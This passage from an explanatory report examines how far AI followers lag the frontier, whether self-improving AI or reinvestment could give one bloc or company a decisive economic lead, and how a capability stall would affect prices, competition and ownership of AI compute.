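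Theft could cut the lag for a particular model to almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues say that competitors, states and major terrorist groups could steal a model's parameters. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and would have to develop or steal its successor.

Governments can restrict chips more easily than any other input to AI. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of these controls and because expanding China's own chip production is difficult. Smuggling foreign chips and renting them through the cloud weaken the controls. Segal adds that if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of capital and energy, and AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly, states such as India, Japan and the members of the European Union may never catch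 up.

### Measured lags in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure a lag by finding how long ago the frontier was at the level of the follower's best model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because a model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

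The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models attempted 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. China's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the network attack.

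*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared two indices for Kimi K3 and got very different results.

| Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch's index |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch's index |
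| Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch's index |
| Kimi K3 and US models (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Estimate of Epoch's index |
| Kimi K3 and US models (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis's index |
| Open-weight and closed models (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | Hacking tests |
| Open-weight and closed models (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | Hacking tests |
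| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 | Questions about photos of furniture assembly |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch's hacking index |

The outlier of about a month and a half comes from an index that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

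The measured lag also depends on the date, because a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows until its next release. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same Artificial Analysis index to put GLM-5.2 about 3.4 months behind. The release of Kimi K3 then cut the open-weight lag by more than half in a single day. Epoch's daily average is therefore a better guide to the typical lag than a measurement taken just after a strong release.

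Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the arrival of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 rivalled the American models on general benchmarks, whereas Amodei was talking about hacking. Epoch's October figure for the hacking gap, measured on a newer Chinese model, is still within Amodei's range.

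All these figures describe the past, and followers could take longer to match today's frontier. scaling01 extrapolates that Chinese developers will need about nine to eleven months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026.

Benchmarks probably understate the lag. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do. Amazon (2026) gave an example when it released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. It compared models on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training.

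| Model | DeepSWE score (%) | Amazon's private tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous generation) | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, previous generation) | 60.1 | 40.8 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on the public test and loses to it by almost 27 on the private one. Amazon chose the private tasks and wants people to use Ergo, which is a reason to doubt Ergo's lead over Kimi but not the high scores of the closed models, which compete with Ergo. On the private tasks, Ergo and Kimi are ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, and the model from the French company Mistral is slightly behind Opus 4.8. Amazon lists no closed models from between the two generations,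 so the lag can't be dated precisely from its results, but given those results, a lag of a month or two is hard to believe for this kind of work.

Public lags also leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released. A benchmark score usually doesn't reflect how much compute the model needed, which matters to anyone who wants to run many copies. AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, which causes a smaller error in the other direction by making the lag look longer than it is.

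### Whether a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive lead

The calculations of the gap are based on the assumption that the lag stays the same when the pace of progress changes. Kokotajlo made much the same assumption in 2019 when he argued that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, and he later decided that the assumption was a mistake.

He imagined AI as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that during the original, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough with AI. Technology companies often have leads of that size. In the 19th century, rivals had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas in one building and would need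 to protect them for only a few years. So a company might start with a sufficient lead and keep it.

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that it is a mistake to confuse a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 90 ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals discover 30 a year, it is three years ahead. If they speed up to 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

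He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where everybody keeps their ideas secret, and it matches the fixed lag in the calculations above. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

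The correction removes most of the argument's force. Faster progress that everyone shares shortens both the lead a would-be conqueror needs and the lead it has, so it gives the leader no extra advantage. In the formula g^L, if growth (g) becomes ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale and the lag (L) falls to a tenth, the gap stays the same.

Kokotajlo still partly held to the conclusion. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough of an edge. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research does, though he was unsure whether that would outweigh the automatic shortening of the lead. Christiano, who had disputed the original argument, agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

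Recent data offer a rough test of whether lags shrink as progress speeds up. The length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles in roughly half the time it used to, so lags would also have to fall by about half to keep the capability gap constant. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find a fall of about that size. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, but 4.8 months to match the first closed model of the agent "era" that followed. However, the researchers chose the eras and benchmarks themselves, and they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though the open model Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

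Epoch's general index shows no such fall. The open-weight lag grew from three months to four, and the gap from about seven points to eight, a change too small to distinguish from measurement error. AISI's lags for hacking did get shorter, but by less than half. These results suggest that followers have kept up with most of the recent acceleration, so most of it was probably the shared kind.

That could change if the acceleration came from inside the leading company and its rivals didn't share it. The time by which they trail the leader would then start to grow. Anthropic's recent speed-up, which METR tentatively attributes mostly to AI, would be an early example if the company's rivals aren't getting the same help from their own models.

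## How an early lead can grow until rivals cannot close it

A follower that stays a fixed number of months behind catches up soon after the leader stops improving. A lead lasts longer only if it helps the leader extend it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in February, models when this happens between two economic blocs. The leading bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps widening and the follower becomes less and less able to contest it. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this advantage concerns income and can build up over many years.

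### Three feedbacks in RAND's model

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their AI (q), how widely their economies use it (d, for deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity, and doubling a gap squares the ratio. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold. In simplified notation, once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

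- change in q = a·q + β·(the smaller of d and h)
- change in d = b·d + ρ·q − τ·(the amount by which d exceeds h, if it does)
- change in h = c·h + μ·y

Here y is the income gap. If investment adjusts quickly, y equals q + d, or q + h when hardware limits deployment. The numbers a, b and c are the rates at which each gap would grow by itself, and a negative rate means that the follower catches up. For example, if a is −0.14, the quality gap halves in about five years. The other letters measure how the gaps affect one another: β is how much the leader learns from deployment, ρ is how much improvements in AI widen its use, μ is how much of any extra income goes into hardware, and τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back.

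The simplest feedback is AI improving AI. If *a* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it do better AI research, and the quality gap grows even without the other two feedbacks. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, although a small positive value would produce only slow growth.

In the deployment feedback, wider use of a product gives its developer more data about what works, which improves the product and attracts more users. Even if a and b are negative, meaning that the follower would catch up in both quality and deployment without this feedback, the lead widens when βρ is greater than ab. If a and b are both −0.2, ab is 0.04. The lead then widens if the links are strong, with β and ρ both at 0.9, because βρ is 0.81. It closes if both are only 0.1, because βρ is 0.01.

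Reinvestment matters when hardware is scarce. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more again. The lead then widens if βμ is greater than a(c + μ), where β is the strength of learning and μ is the level of reinvestment. If a and c are both −0.2 and learning is strong (β = 0.9), μ must exceed about 0.036, which is about twelve times Sytsma's lowest value of 0.003. That value corresponds roughly to what the world now spends on cloud infrastructure as a share of its output, and the highest, 0.1, to a wartime mobilisation. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it later holds the follower back if the leader can add hardware faster.

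The self-improvement loop ends when frontier capability stops rising. The deployment loop can outlast a stall for a while, because a company can learn from its customers how to make a product cheaper or more reliable without making it more capable. In Sytsma's equations, the reinvestment loop can't run on unchanged technology. If deployment teaches the leader nothing (β is zero) and the follower is catching up in quality, the quality gap closes first, then the deployment gap, and then the income gap that was paying for the hardware. A stall that left nothing to learn would therefore end all three loops. The model may understate the reinvestment loop, since a bloc with far more chips could still run far more copies of the same AI.

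### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew 4,000 combinations of them at random and simulated 20 years of competition for each. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower and the gap was still widening. At that point, a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times as much on it each year as the follower's whole economy produces.

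About half the runs reached this 100-fold gap. The share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. With fast investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share from 46% to 62%. About a fifth of all runs converged towards parity. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

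Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) involved AI that improved itself. The other 82 reached it through accumulation alone, 80 through reinvestment and only two through deployment. Deployment alone is rarely enough because a leader that keeps deploying more AI runs into a hardware limit, after which its growth rate depends on reinvestment. According to Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

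Most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for a, the strength of self-improvement, so it would be a mistake to read these shares as probabilities. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about 62% of draws, and with the other ranges Sytsma chose, any positive value makes the gap widen. If the range for a had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

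The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a chain of estimates and guesses. Sytsma supposes that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, that automating research would quadruple that pace, that only the leader can automate research, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up is unavailable to the follower. There is even less evidence for β and ρ, which Sytsma drew from the whole range between 0 and 1. Sytsma also drew the two independently, although a country that learns a lot from deployment may well reinvest a lot too.

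Comparing the simulated runs with and without self-improving AI is more informative, because the results don't depend on how often self-improvement occurs, though they still depend on the ranges of the parameters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-improving AI, and 1,942 of these, or nearly 80%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, 82 did, or about 5%. The difference suggests that continued progress is much less likely to produce extreme inequality between blocs if AI doesn't speed up its own development.

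The model also leaves out much of what would decide who holds power. It has only two blocs, so the follower can't ally or trade with a third. Income is an imperfect measure of military strength, since a much poorer country with nuclear weapons may still be able to deter a richer one. The model treats each bloc as a unit, so it can't show whether a government, a few companies or the whole population controls the leader's wealth. Sytsma assumes that AI can do all human work, that its owners can control it, and that the gaps affect each other in the same way however large they become. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

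### How the follower's countermeasures fared

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on market access to stop the leader's AI from spreading to other countries. Of the runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the table shows the share in which the response kept the gap below that level until year 20.

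| Response | Strength | With self-improving AI (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works much better against accumulation because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without self-improving AI and 1.3 years with it.

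Part of this difference comes from the size of the measures. Medium denial subtracts 0.04 from a, which can be as high as 0.50, and containment doesn't change a at all. In most runs with self-improving AI, the follower therefore slows the loop without stopping it. A measure that reduced the leader's research more would have worked better in the model, but the follower would need to control something the leader can't do without.

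Timing matters most against self-improving AI. In runs with self-improvement, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time when the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly with delay. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while weak and medium denial became less effective the longer the follower waited. Acting early therefore matters more for a follower with weak measures. This is awkward because a government would probably agree only to weak measures before the danger is obvious.

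### Whether AI research could accelerate without more chips

Nearly all the extreme outcomes depend on AI improving itself, so it matters whether that feedback loop could keep going. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case where AI does all AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but the remaining improvements are harder to find.

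They illustrate the balance with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to need 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start.

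Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with an r of 0.7, software would improve roughly 30-fold in the first year, so a developer could gain a large temporary lead even while its progress was slowing. In either case, r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a fixed number of chips.

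Past research gives rough estimates of r. For computer vision, the estimate Eth and Davidson consider most relevant is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's own best guess is between 1 and 4, partly because these figures leave out improvements in what AI can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

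The main objection is that researchers need compute as well as ideas. Past improvements in software came while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so chips may account for some of the gains credited to researchers. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this cuts the returns by about a factor of three, to below 1. The calculation gives compute a weight of about two thirds in producing research, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research output by only 26%.

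Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This reply is weaker if the experiments that matter have to be nearly as large as the frontier systems they are meant to improve, because then the need for compute grows as AI advances.

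The data don't settle whether a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used two models to analyse four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Researchers could make up for a shortage of compute in one model, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier systems. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion isn't possible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs, but they say it is unclear whether it does.

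Training time could be another limit, because a year's worth of progress can't happen in five weeks if it requires a three-month training run. Developers could instead keep improving a system they have already trained, but nobody knows how much progress that would bring.

More copies of an AI also don't help with tasks it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates improvements that let the same chips do more research from improvements that reduce the share of research only people can do. Research needs all its tasks done, so extra AI labour adds less and less while people remain the bottleneck. If AI capabilities stalled before AI could do all research, the self-improvement loop would weaken even if AI kept getting cheaper to run.

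Feedback effects that are each too weak to accelerate AI progress may do so together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up three effects: AI improves algorithms, income from AI pays for training compute and data, and the same income pays for research compute. In their model, progress accelerates if the combined strength exceeds 1, so three effects of 0.4 each would produce acceleration together, though each would fade out alone. One company's rising revenue is enough to start the two income effects, even without an economy-wide boom. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the direct feedback from AI to algorithms is still too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

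They also expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which could cause short bursts of acceleration. If a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double its speed. By itself, such a burst would give a developer only a temporary lead.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate through growth alone. In an ordinary economy, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would keep accelerating. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

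Suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and that one economy starts out twice as large as another. The larger initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After five years the larger is three times the size of the smaller, after nine years 11 times, and after nine years and eleven months more than 100 times. In this model, the larger economy becomes infinite after ten years.

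Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already produce more than half together. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half on its own through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution. The US share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the US share would reach about 73%.

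No country can make everything it needs. Chip production, for instance, depends on specialised suppliers in many countries. But if cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its former level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It could also reduce its dependence on others gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

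Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can buy it, take it apart or steal it. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. If a German company used American AI to build robots in its factories, the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales and make the country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks this would take an unusually determined effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to shut out authoritarian states.

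A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because if AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and be able to leak them or spy for a rival. The commenter thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This secrecy might protect software, but a buyer could still take apart a robot to copy it. If AI stopped improving while the leader was still building factories, followers could also get equally good AI before most of the industrial growth had happened.

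If technology reached a ceiling, other countries would normally catch up eventually, unless the leader had already taken resources they needed. Forethought's main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after losing its technological lead. A country with 60% might be able to claim only 60%, unless arriving first let it take everything. This argument requires a huge expansion into space, so it has little bearing on the next few years, but it shows how a stall could preserve inequality instead of reducing it.

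Forethought thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though this is unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and its machines could double their own number every month, it would pass $400 trillion within nine months. If they doubled once a year, which is closer to Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level, it would take almost nine years. By then the company would probably have lost its monopoly or faced government intervention.

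Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would respond with force, and this omission may be the biggest weakness of its argument. Chan and colleagues warn that if a state seemed about to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or attack it first. A country also can't hide the factories and power plants it would need to outgrow the world. In the example of the two growing economies, the larger is only three times the size of the smaller halfway through the ten years, so the leading country would have to deter an attack for years before its economic lead could protect it.

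## What a stall does to prices, competition and ownership

If frontier capability stops rising, followers can catch up with the leader, and several companies end up selling much the same product. Competition pushes the price down towards cost, which may itself keep falling for years. Customers gain, but companies that borrowed heavily in the hope of selling ever better models may go bankrupt. Richer companies can then buy their data centres and hire their staff, so a stall could leave fewer companies in control of AI even while making it cheap for everyone.

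### How cheap today's AI could become

Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a $1 billion workload would cost less than $1,000 within ten years, even if investment stopped growing. They think this would very probably lead to commoditisation, in which many suppliers sell interchangeable products at low margins.

The calculation assumes that chips and software keep improving after progress at the frontier has stopped. The table shows what the same workload would cost if they improved more slowly or not at all.

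| What keeps improving | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and software, fourfold a year together | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| Chips 1.5-fold, software 1.5-fold | $7.7 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Chips only, 1.5-fold | $88 million | $39 million | $17 million |
| Neither | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

After ten years, the cost with better chips alone is about 18,000 times the cost in the top row, so most of the predicted fall depends on software. Software efficiency could well keep improving through a stall, because engineers who can't make models more capable can still make them cheaper. Leicht (2024) observed in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* that money was already moving from capability towards efficiency. But if a spending crash also deprived researchers of compute for experiments, the second row might be more accurate.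 The difference matters less for everyday uses, because better chips alone would cut the cost of a $1,000 job to about $17 in ten years.

The prices customers pay have recently fallen faster than in any row of the table. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of what developers charge for a fixed benchmark score. One found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year from 2023, the other 13-fold on average. Part of the fall comes from companies accepting lower profit margins, which can't continue once prices reach cost.

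Newer chips also seem to run AI agents better than their raw computing power suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute grew 2.6-fold. The hardware factor of 1.5 may therefore be too low for agents.

While progress continues, research and large simulations could absorb much of the new compute, keeping the cost of serving customers higher than the table suggests. A stall might lower that cost by freeing compute from research. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it stopped developing better models, it could do about twice as much work for customers with the same chips.

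### Why interchangeable models earn so little

In late 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra) described the market for leading models as close to what economists call Bertrand competition. When two companies sell identical products, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it just covers the cost of serving one more customer. That leaves nothing to pay for training. At the time, OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's when users compared their answers, and many observers believed prices barely covered running costs.

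In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released better models by then, but a stall would prevent today's leaders from doing the same, so they could face a similar number of competitors with nothing newer to sell.

A stall also removes one cause of concentration. While frontier models keep improving, a developer has to keep paying for new and more expensive ones. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year. At that rate, if customers paid enough to support five such developers this year and their payments didn't grow, they could support only one next year. But the market has grown too, and Korinek and Vipra found it unclear whether the market or compute spending would grow faster. Once progress stops, a developer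 with a good model no longer needs to replace it, and could survive on modest revenue if it had little debt.

Many companies do have debt, however, and falling prices make it harder to repay. If prices fall fourfold a year along with costs, customers must use four times as much AI each year to keep sellers' revenue constant. If usage only doubles, revenue halves while the debt stays the same, which can bankrupt AI companies even as lower prices give more people access to AI.

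### Who owns the chips and who trains the models

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, thanks to chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, although all three train competing models. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

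Investment adds to these ties. Korinek and Vipra list Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among Anthropic's investors, and Microsoft and Nvidia among OpenAI's. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Google therefore competes with Anthropic, supplies it and invests in it.

AI developers are trying to depend less on rented computing. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill came to just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI labs are themselves coming to own huge data centres. A rival can't price a developer out of chips it owns, but the developer bears more of the loss if demand is lower than expected.

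The number of companies at the frontier depends on the measure. Our World in Data finds that OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google made the seven models with the most estimated training compute. About half of the notable models in its data have no estimate, including many of the newest, so the true number of companies is probably higher. By usage, the market looks much more open. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. US agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

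| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | 1 |

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, so its customers are probably more willing than most to change supplier. Even so, the market for models is clearly less concentrated than the supply of the chips they run on. Concentration is higher by country than by company. The index rises to about 5,500 when Akimitsu groups developers of frontier models by nationality, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. A stall that helped small American and Chinese developers catch up with large ones would hardly change the concentration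 by country.

### How a funding collapse could leave fewer owners

In autumn 2026, lenders began to doubt some AI companies even though the models were still improving. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports that global AI funding fell from $239 billion in the first quarter to $103 billion in the third. A chart in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) shows that companies issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September. Both sources expect AI to keep advancing, but these declines suggest how funding could fall in a stall.

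CoreWeave, a company that borrows money to build data centres and rents them to AI developers, has been the most prominent casualty. It owed nearly $50 billion, according to 观察者网's *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. In the second quarter, CoreWeave lost $626 million and paid $640 million in net interest, so it would have roughly broken even without its debts. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes The Economist as reporting that the yield on one CoreWeave bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, and that the price of insurance against default implied a probability above 60% that the company would fail to pay within five years. Such figures usually exaggerate the danger, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive pointed to its contracts, worth about $104 billion in future revenue, but that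 revenue depends on whether its customers, who include OpenAI, can pay.

Investors considered the richest companies much safer borrowers. In mid-October, a year's insurance on $100 of debt cost $2.88 for Oracle and over $10 for CoreWeave, while the rates for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia were at record highs but still well below Oracle's. At the end of the month, *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cited a warning by Elon Musk that hundreds of companies like CoreWeave could fail. The largest technology companies had raised tens of billions of dollars that same week. Borrowing $10 billion costs $1.6 billion a year in interest at 16% and $500 million at 5%. Over several lean years, that difference can force companies paying the higher rate to sell to those paying the lower one.

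A buyer can sometimes get a start-up's staff and technology without acquiring the whole company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and describe similar ones between Amazon and Adept, and between Google DeepMind and Character.ai. They suspect the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason for these deals. Antitrust authorities took an interest in the Inflection deal as a possible takeover in disguise.

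Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened after the American railroad busts. Railroad construction peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of US output by Fortune's (2026) estimate, though the chart in Parekh's post puts the railroads' peak at 2.2%. About a quarter of all railroads went bankrupt in each of the 1873 and 1893 busts, according to the investment firm Alhambra Partners. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts that J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines and that seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s.

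Five companies already own 71% of AI compute, so its ownership is more concentrated than that of American railroads was after thirty years of bankruptcies and mergers. If the seven railroad groups had been equal in size and everyone else tiny, the concentration index for the whole country would have been only about 635. But the railroads had more power than that national figure suggests, because a farmer could use only the lines that passed nearby. Renters of AI chips can usually choose among data centres far away, so the owners have less power over each customer.

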